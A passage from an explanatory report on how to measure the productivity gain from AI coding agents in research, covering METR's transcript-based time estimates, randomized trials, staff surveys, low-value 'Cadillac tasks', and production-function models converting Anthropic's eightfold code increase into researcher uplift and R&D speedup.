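The team-week gives the agents no credit for tasks that needed help, which is harsh given OpenAI's finding that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. Suppose half of the team's 108 failed tasks could be rescued with one more hour of human help each. The agents would earn another 162 hours of credit, and people would spend another 54 hours helping them. The net credit would rise to 284 hours, or 7.1 researchers, which is more than the gross credit for unaided successes alone. The estimate of 4.4 researchers is therefore too low if help is quick and effective.

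The most detailed records of such help come from *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers used agents to build it. The team collected 769 task records from 56 participants and asked them to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76% moved forward because a person intervened, while agents recovered on their own in 23%. People added context or clarified the requirements in 35% of cases, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in another 35%, and took over the work in fewer than 1%.

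Kwa's equation assumes that a person redoes every rejected attempt from scratch, taking the full time H. This was evidently rare in the Atria Dawn project. Participants reported substantive revisions to 56.5% of the main AI outputs, and in three quarters of the revised tasks the AI made the changes itself after human feedback. These figures are based on people's recollections of one project and don't include how long each intervention took. But they suggest that fH overestimates the human time that failures require when a person can guide the agent to correct its work.

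The minutes per intervention probably grow with the length of the task. At OpenAI's 35% success rate, a six-hour task yields an average credit of 2.1 hours. If supervision still takes half an hour, delegating saves 1.6 hours, compared with 0.88 hours for one of the team's three-hour tasks. If supervision takes an hour and a half, the saving shrinks to 0.6 hours, and if it takes more than 2.1 hours, the team would have done better without the agent. Supervision time depends largely on how much agent work a person has to read to find out what went wrong. In the Atria Dawn project, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 in four weeks, so people had more to catch up on each time they stepped in.

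The net credit also depends on whose time goes into supervision. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for greater expertise. If the same is true of agents in a laboratory, supervision falls disproportionately on the most expert people. Subtracting their hours one for one from an average engineer's hours would then overstate the net credit.

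### Using a language model to estimate the hours

Few teams write down how long each task would have taken by hand, and even fewer record how long they spend supervising the agent. An easier option is to have a language model estimate the times from records afterwards. Anthropic did this with 100,000 Claude.ai conversations, having Claude estimate how long each task had taken with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. In February 2026, METR adapted the method to coding agents, using 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

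For each person and day, METR divided the estimated time without AI by the time spent with it. METR measured the time spent by splitting the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents.

METR estimated the time without AI in two steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarizing what the agent did, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced software engineer who already knew the context would need to produce the successful part of the output. METR instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

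METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones. Four staff members made 26 of these from their own transcripts, and one made the other 8 from the resulting code changes and issue reports. On average, GPT-5 came within a factor of two to three of the human figure, with some larger misses. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83, so GPT-5 is fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Estimates can correlate well and still be consistently too long, however, and GPT-5's were longer than the human ones in most of the 34 cases.

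The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold for one person to about 13-fold for another. METR regards these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, and gives several reasons why they are probably too high:

- GPT-5 tends to assume success when a user quits a session without complaint.
- It reads each transcript separately, so if someone starts over in a new session, it may credit both attempts.
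- People mostly do the work they specialize in, and would have done it faster by hand than a generic experienced engineer.
- When METR asked several of the staff how much faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, every answer was below the computed factor.

The ten-minute windows may add to the problem. If someone spends half an hour reading an agent's code without messaging it, the denominator doesn't include that time.

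Even an accurate factor would apply only to the part of the day spent with the agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings with none. Her work that day would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so her overall gain is 2.5-fold.

For the invented team-week, METR's method would credit the agents with 276 hours of successful output and divide by the 100 hours people spent with them, for a factor of 2.76. Kwa's equation gives 1.42 for the same week. The results differ because Kwa's equation counts the full three hours needed to finish each failed task by hand. METR's method gives failures no credit but omits that time, because work done without the agent leaves no transcript. A reader who sees "2.8 times faster" and "1.4 times faster" might conclude that one team had much better agents, when the two figures describe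 the same agents doing the same tasks.

METR found one sign that the method captures savings from running several agents at once, which one-task-at-a-time experiments would miss. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. With only seven people, METR can't say that running more agents caused the larger savings. The additional tasks may also have been less valuable.

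### Errors in the estimated hours

Net credit subtracts supervision time, which a team could measure, from gross credit, which it can only estimate. Errors in the estimates therefore change net credit by a larger proportion than gross credit. If the team's tasks would really have taken 1.5 hours each instead of 3, gross credit halves to 138 hours, but net credit falls by almost four fifths, to 38 hours. If they would have taken only one hour each, gross credit is 92 hours, less than the 100 hours of supervision, and the team loses time by using the agents. An error of a factor of three is within the usual range for GPT-5's individual estimates. Over 200 tasks, some of these errors would average out, but a general tendency to overestimate would not.

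Errors can inflate the total even if estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose two tasks would each take 3 hours, but one is estimated at double that (6 hours) and the other at half (1.5 hours). The estimates add up to 7.5 hours instead of 6. People and models tend to misjudge durations by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes, so adding up their estimates gives too large a total.

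Using one average length for successes and failures also biases the estimate upward, because agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Anthropic found the same pattern in everyday use of Claude. Suppose that half of the team's tasks take 2 hours and half take 4, and that agents complete 56% of the short ones and 36% of the long ones. The overall success rate is still 46% and the average length still 3 hours, but the gross credit is 56 × 2 + 36 × 4 = 256 hours, not 276. The difference is modest for this narrow range of task lengths, but it could be very large for a list that runs from ten-minute fixes to week-long projects, so anyone using this method should credit each completed task with its own estimate.

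A team can reduce all of these errors by timing people on a random sample of the tasks it would otherwise delegate. Even 20 timed tasks would show whether the estimates run high or low overall. Timing them would also settle whose hours the account uses, which greatly affected the comparison between the team's success rate and METR's time horizons.

### Tasks that nobody would have done by hand

Some completed tasks have no sensible estimate of how long a human would have taken. The Atria Dawn team asked participants how long their own part of each task would have taken without AI, with the same scope, quality requirements and other resources. Participants gave a usable answer for 455 completed tasks.

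| Estimated time without AI | Share of completed tasks |
|---|---|
| Up to half an hour | 6.4% |
| Half an hour to 2 hours | 10.1% |
| 2 to 8 hours | 23.1% |
| More than 8 hours | 27.3% |
| Infeasible without AI | 33.2% |

Converting these answers into total hours requires assigning hours to the tasks in the last two rows. If each task in the first three rows counts as the midpoint of its band, tasks over 8 hours count as 8, and infeasible tasks count as zero, then 100 tasks in these proportions total about 350 hours. If tasks in both of the last two rows instead count as 20 hours, the total is about 1,340 hours, 90% of which comes from those two rows, for which nobody has a real estimate.

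Whether a task is "infeasible" also depends on who is answering. A researcher who has never written code for graphics chips might call such a task infeasible, while a specialist could do it in an afternoon. The agent did work for which the researcher would have needed an expert she didn't have. In researcher-hours, the task is worth the time a person of the stated skill would have needed, which could be quite short. Other tasks may be infeasible because they would take anyone months.

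Anthropic's largest example is of this second kind. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Crediting four years of labor to a single month makes Claude equivalent to 48 engineers. That may be a fair estimate of the size of the job, but Anthropic seems unlikely to have assigned 48 engineers to it, or one engineer for four years. Without Claude, the company would probably have left the errors in place or reduced them in some cheaper way, so it did not save four years of anyone's time.

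Smaller cases are common and can make up much of the total. One METR staff member labeled 8 of their code changes and would not have done about half of them without AI. That half accounted for roughly 47% of the estimated hours. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks", meaning low-value work that would take a long time by hand. If the same share of the invented team's credited hours were of this kind, only 146 of its 276 hours would replace work that people would otherwise have done. Subtracting 100 hours of supervision would leave a net saving of 46 hours, or a little over one researcher. The other 130 hours of output may still be worth having, but its value depends little on how long a person would have taken to produce it.

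## Measuring how much faster researchers work with AI

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a person's output or cuts the time a set of tasks takes. Uplift studies try to measure it directly by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. This comparison automatically includes the time people spend writing instructions, checking results and redoing failures. Crediting agents for completed tasks, by contrast, requires an estimate of how long each task would have taken by hand.

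A randomized trial randomly selects which people or tasks get AI. Apart from luck, the two groups then differ only in their use of AI, so a trial can show that AI caused a change. But trials are slow and expensive, and people have to agree to work without AI. A survey asks people how much more they get done with AI than they would without it. Surveys are cheap and can cover a whole job, but respondents have to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. A before-and-after comparison uses records that companies already keep, such as counts of code changes, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period.

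OpenAI's figures show how hard that separation is. In August 2026, OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The number had risen along with the use of coding agents, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly. That summer, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident, and training activity fell sharply for reasons unrelated to how helpful the agents were.

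### A trial in which AI slowed people down

The best-known randomized trial in this field is now mostly of historical interest as a measurement of AI, but its finding about people's beliefs still matters. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who completed 246 real tasks averaging two hours each. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Earlier experiments had found that AI helped, but they used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server.

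Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. METR paid them $150 an hour. Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, nobody could seem more productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

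Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, according to the follow-up by METR (2026). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. The uplift they perceived was about 1.5 times the uplift METR measured. Experts who knew the study's design were further off. Those in economics predicted that tasks would take 39% less time, and those in machine learning predicted 38% less.

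The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, although they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was the AI's low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Another was the developers' familiarity with the work, since the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. This fits the gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code. An AI tool that would save a newcomer days may save little time for someone who already knows which line to change. The trial is too small to establish how much each factor contributed.

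The trial also shows that output counts can mislead. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, and roughly a quarter more per hour actually worked. A company counting lines would have recorded a gain where the trial found a loss, which is one reason to be careful with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Time horizons grew about twelvefold in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released. Becker and colleagues also expected even early-2025 AI to help more on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

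### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published these estimates:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
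| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The two later intervals include zero, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about how much AI helps, mainly because the trial lacked much of the work that people expected AI to help with most.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI on randomly chosen tasks, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

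If developers hold back even a few tasks from a trial, the result can miss most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has ten three-hour tasks, and AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to half an hour each. The whole list takes 30 hours without AI and 22.5 with it, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured uplift is 1.

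In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD found a speedup of 6% across all the published data, with 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favorable cases in the data. This raised the overall speedup to about 20%. TFD offers this as a rough exercise, not a correction. The 20% estimate would be far too low if many of the missing tasks were like the one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI.

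Timing the work was another problem. Some developers told METR that they did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. In the invented team-week, a delegated task takes half an hour of a person's attention and an average of 6.2 hours of agent running time, so a researcher could record either 0.5 or 6.7 hours. If the task would take three hours without AI, recording 6.7 hours would make it appear that AI had more than doubled the time.

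METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but people who rely on AI would have even more reason not to take part. A trial could instead compare people using this year's model to people using last year's. Nobody would have to give up AI, but the result would show only the newer model's gain over the older one.

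### What surveys ask, and what people answer

Partly because of these problems, surveys have become the main source of recent uplift figures. In the largest detailed one, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them one question about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value, which it defines as "what you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

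The median speed gain was 3×, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4× and 2×. METR had expected the speed gain to be higher, because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise take too long to be worthwhile. The mismatch between answers to two of the value questions was more surprising. One was about the fraction of their work's value that people would have produced without AI, and METR had designed it to give roughly the reciprocal of the other, which was about how long equally valuable work would have taken. Because people answered these two versions of the same question inconsistently, the second digit of any of these medians means little.

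Respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure resembles what developers in its first trial believed at the time. The trial found that those developers were slower with AI, so the two estimates may agree only because they share an error. If people still overestimate by the same factor of 1.5, the 2026 figure would fall to about 1.3×, but nobody knows whether they do.

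METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value. METR thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and it suspected that the gain in that case was in quantity rather than value. The sample may also lean toward people with strong views on AI, since only about 2% of those METR emailed responded.

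Anthropic has used staff surveys for decisions as well as publicity. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate its research jobs. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether it could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One said yes, and four thought it would have an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around the model. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents.

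In a larger poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic says the question covered the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, which should exclude tasks they took up only because of AI. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of their current tasks and so overestimate their gains. Anthropic also expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4×, because many people may not have thought carefully about the definition.

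Anthropic's experience with individual successes supports the same conclusion. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, there were several reports that it had made a major research contribution of its own. Anthropic followed up and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Nobody seems to have checked the less impressive reports for overlooked successes, so the follow-up could only lower estimates of the model's contribution.

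OpenAI's November 2026 question about giving up colleagues, described earlier, also gives an estimate of uplift. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the median answer of 40% means that six people with agents produce as much as ten without, an uplift of 1.67×. The assumption is crude, but the result is well within the range of answers to METR's value questions and far below Anthropic's 4×. The researchers' complaints about the agents' judgment might explain why they weren't willing to give up more colleagues.

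| Survey | What people had to estimate | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR, speed | How much longer their tasks would take without AI | 3× |
| METR, value: time | Months needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month" | 1.4–2× (range of the three value medians) |
| METR, value: copies | How many "people just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" but without AI their team would have to hire to replace them | Same range |
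| METR, value: fraction | The fraction of the value they would have produced without AI | Same range |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway | About 4× |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Share of the team they would trade for three months of agent access | 40% |

The question about copies is the closest to asking for a researcher-equivalent. METR expected it to give larger numbers than the question about time, because larger teams get less done per person. The answers showed no clear sign of this. Either coordination slows larger teams less than METR assumed or, more likely, respondents didn't take it into account.

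### Three measures of the same gain

METR explains the gap between speed and value in a note on uplift. AI makes some tasks faster, so people do more of them, and the size of the gain depends on which tasks one counts. *Uplift on old tasks* is the time without AI divided by the time with AI for the tasks a person would do if AI did not exist. *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. *Uplift in value* is the factor by which the value of the person's work rises when they can change tasks.

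In METR's example, a software engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so she produces four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her time equally, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

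Her old tasks took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 8/6, or +33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value depends on how much she cares about each kind of output. METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or about +41%.

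The measures diverge much more when AI has a larger effect. In METR's extreme example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, while a document still takes an hour. The engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to four of each.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours / (4 + 0.8 hours) | +67% |
| Value | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | +124% |
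| New tasks | (4 + 20 hours) / 8 hours | +200% |

The order follows because she chooses her tasks. With AI, she could have kept the old mix and produced 1.67 times as much of everything. She chose a different mix, so her new output must be worth at least 1.67 times as much to her as her old output. Without AI, she could have produced the new mix at a third of the quantity. She preferred the old mix, so her old output must have been worth at least a third of her new output, which means the value of her output at most tripled. Economists use the same reasoning to bound how much a change in prices affects the cost of living.

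The argument assumes that she knows how much AI speeds up each task, and the first METR trial gives reason to doubt that. Suppose AI has no effect on either task in the first example, but she believes it makes pull requests much faster, so she writes six of them and only two documents. Both time measures are 1, but the value of her work falls from 4 to √12 ≈ 3.46, a loss of 13%. METR also notes that people may spend time on AI now to learn how to use it, which would make current value a poor guide to their choices.

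Measurements can also mix old and new tasks by accident. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. The estimate combines a pre-AI list of occupational tasks with an 80% time saving based on what people asked Claude to do. Someone whose job includes translation may give Claude the passages it handles well and translate the rest by hand. An 80% saving on those passages would then be weak evidence of the time saved on the job's old translation work, even though both are in the same category.

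### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks is least informative when AI makes a very long task quick. People then do "Cadillac tasks", the low-value jobs mentioned earlier that nobody would have spent the time to do by hand. METR's survey report gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.9×.

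Suppose the website is worth as much to the person as five hours of their ordinary work. Building it took only four hours, so it was worth doing, but it raised the value of the whole week from 40 ordinary hours to just 41, a gain of 2.5%. The person could still truthfully tell a survey that AI had made them almost four times faster. METR had expected more such cases and was surprised that its survey did not show a wider gap between speed and value.

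In the invented team-week, the researchers have 300 hours for their own work after instructing and checking agents, and the agents' work is credited as 276 hours. The week's output would have taken 576 hours without AI. Dividing that by the 400 hours the researchers worked gives an uplift of 1.44. This is uplift on new tasks, because the team chose its 200 delegated tasks knowing that agents were available, so it is normally an upper bound on the gain in value.

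A lower bound depends on how the team spent its time before it had agents, which the table doesn't show. Suppose it spent 300 hours a week on the work it still does itself and 100 hours on the kind of task it now delegates. With agents, each three-hour task takes an average of 2.12 hours of human time, including redoing failures, so the 100 hours shrink to 71. The same work would now take 371 hours instead of 400, an uplift of 1.08. On this assumption, the agents raised the value of the team's work by between 8% and 44%.

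Cadillac tasks could put the true figure near the bottom of that range. If they account for 130 of the 276 credited hours, as in the earlier example, and that work is worthless, the uplift in value falls to 446/400, or 1.12. If that work is worth the same as 20 ordinary hours, the uplift is 1.17. A team could narrow the range by recording, before it delegates each task, whether it would otherwise have done the task by hand.

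### Alignment researchers

None of the uplift figures above is specific to alignment research. The trials studied open-source developers, and METR's survey has no separate figures for alignment researchers. The closest group in the survey is METR's own staff, who evaluate AI systems and reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the trial and have corrected their estimates accordingly. It also thinks their work may differ from other people's, or that they may be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. Either of the last two explanations would make the result more worrying for alignment research, but the survey results aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

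A randomized trial could work for some alignment tasks. Researchers could list monitors they wanted to build, flip a coin to decide which ones to build with AI, and record how long each took to reach the required accuracy. Research into whether a model behaves well when nobody is testing it is much harder to time, because the researcher decides when the evidence is sufficient. A researcher using AI might stop sooner because a fluent analysis convinced her, or later because additional experiments took less effort. METR's second trial had a mild version of this problem, since some developers said that their code quality, or how much they tested and documented, depended on whether they could use AI.

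## Turning a speedup into a number of researchers

When agents speed up only the coding, a researcher's total output rises by less than the coding speedup. Suppose she spends half her time coding, each study needs a fixed amount of code, and agents make coding eight times faster. A 40-hour study now takes 20 hours of other work and 2.5 hours of coding, so she finishes studies 1.78 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double her output. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic ran into this limit once agents were writing much more code. Human review became a bottleneck, and staff came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

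The 1.78 figure is based on the assumption that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, when code takes less effort to write, a researcher can use more of it, for example by running an extra control experiment instead of debating whether it is necessary. Economists describe such trade-offs with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output for any amount of each input. It can turn a measured change in one input, such as lines of code, into an estimate of researcher uplift.

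### Eight times as much code

In July 2026, Kwa did this for Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day. Kwa began with Cobb-Douglas, the most common production function:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and O is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If C grows by a factor of M and O stays the same, Y grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable when asked, so an eightfold increase in code gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5 = 2.83.

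The exponent β is an *elasticity*, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Here, 1% more code yields about 0.5% more research. The uplift depends heavily on β. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the same eightfold increase would give an uplift of 1.87, and at 70% it would give 4.29. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

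### Why substitution hardly changes the answer

Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree of flexibility between code and other work. A more general formula represents this flexibility with a parameter, the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. Suppose the time needed to produce a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work. σ is the percentage by which a researcher then increases her use of code relative to other work. At σ = 0, she keeps the proportions fixed because more of one is useless without more of the other. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas, and she keeps spending the same share of her time on each. Above 1, the two substitute for each other more easily, and she shifts her time toward whichever has become relatively faster to produce.

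Economists call the general formula a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [β C^ρ + (1 − β) O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Let g be the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a person writes per hour. If researchers always divide their time in the way that produces the most research, their uplift U and the rise in code M are

U = [β g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

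Anthropic has published M but not g or σ. So for each value of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding would have to be to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speedup per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
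| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, the research uplift from producing eight times as much code stays within 3% of 2.83. At σ = 0.5, people code 23 times faster but spend little time on it, and research output rises mainly because they have more time for everything else. At σ = 2, coding is less than five times faster, but it takes up most of the day and the additional code is more valuable.

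If Anthropic had instead reported an eightfold increase in coding speed, the uplift would be 2.18 at σ = 0.5 and 4.5 at σ = 2. Kwa therefore prefers code output as a measure, since it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. The narrow range for code output is partly luck, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to e² (about 7.4). If code output had risen twentyfold, the same two values of σ would give uplifts of 3.4 and 6.0, so this method could become less precise as agents write more code.

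*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides some outside evidence on σ. It uses 0.61 for substitution between AI research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, Kwa's uplift is still about 2.8. At zero, researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions, so an eightfold increase in code should be impossible. If they had spent half their time on each, they could at most double their code, even if coding took no time, because the other work would then fill their whole day. Kwa concludes that σ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff code more than 23 times faster and spend under 17% of their time coding.

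Someone already confident that code and other work are poor substitutes could reverse this argument and conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code their research doesn't need.

### Whether the extra code is worth as much

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code for a large training run. Kwa modeled this by making the speedup on high-stakes code the cube root of that on low-stakes code. If people had split their coding time equally between the two before AI, an eightfold increase would mean a speedup of 22.6 times on low-stakes code and 2.8 times on high-stakes code, with an uplift of 2.49. The uplift falls from 2.66 to 2.33 as the low-stakes share rises from 30% to 90%.

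AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first randomized trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

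Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. For wordiness to explain that rise, newer models would have to be far wordier than older ones, which Kwa has not noticed. But researchers may also let their code bloat if they no longer have time to read it. A company could measure this bloat by having an AI delete every line it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the programs do, then comparing how much remains.

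Some of the new code may also be for Cadillac tasks, which add little to research. Suppose that three quarters of Anthropic's code is now for such tasks and that each line of it is worth a tenth of an ordinary line. Then eight times as much code is worth only 2.6 times as much, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.61. The CES formula already assumes that each additional line is worth less than the last, so a discount this large requires some further reason why people would write so much low-value code.

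Poor use of time could be such a reason. All of Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their hours to produce the most research, but researchers may also code because agents make it fun. Suppose agents make coding five times faster and a researcher raises her coding time from 50% to 80% of the week. She produces 5 × 0.8/0.5 = 8 times as much code, but only 0.4 times as much of everything else. Under Cobb-Douglas, her output rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79, whereas keeping her old schedule would have raised it by √5 = 2.24. An estimate based only on her code would be √8 = 2.83.

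The figure may also cover people who do little research, because Anthropic averages over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. Code for a commercial product can be valuable without advancing research, and Kwa concedes that research would have sped up less if the gain were concentrated among people writing that kind of code. Anthropic also describes the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, which matters because output per engineer was already rising in 2025.

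Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper on the first trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. In a comment that Kwa published with the analysis, Rush suggests that the code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it may have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, for an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about which people the figure covers.

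Kwa still estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone and thinks it is probably above 2. One reason is that the models include no speedup from AI on the other half of the job. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Rush's discounts and Kwa's view that they are too large are both guesses, and Anthropic has not published the data that could show who is right. The code count seems compatible with any uplift from about 1.6 to 3.2.

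### Adding computing power

Researcher uplift is not the same as *R&D speedup*, the factor by which overall research progress quickens. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and thinking faster does not provide more chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that treats progress as another Cobb-Douglas function:

R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

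With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 gives an R&D speedup of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the pace of R&D requires an uplift of about 3.5. The invented team's uplift of 1.44 would speed up its research by only 22%.

This could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress attributable to AI. An uplift above 2 can be consistent with that statement because uplift and R&D speedup are different quantities. In the first quarter of 2026, just before the statement, Anthropic's code output was 5.8 times the baseline, which gives an uplift of 2.41 and an R&D speedup of 1.62. Whether 1.62 is "well short" of 2 is debatable, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's reasoning because it hasn't published its method.

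Kwa does not find the lower number reassuring, because Anthropic's threshold excludes growth in computing power. Computing power is tripling every year, which alone multiplies the research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast, even though AI's own contribution would still be less than a doubling.

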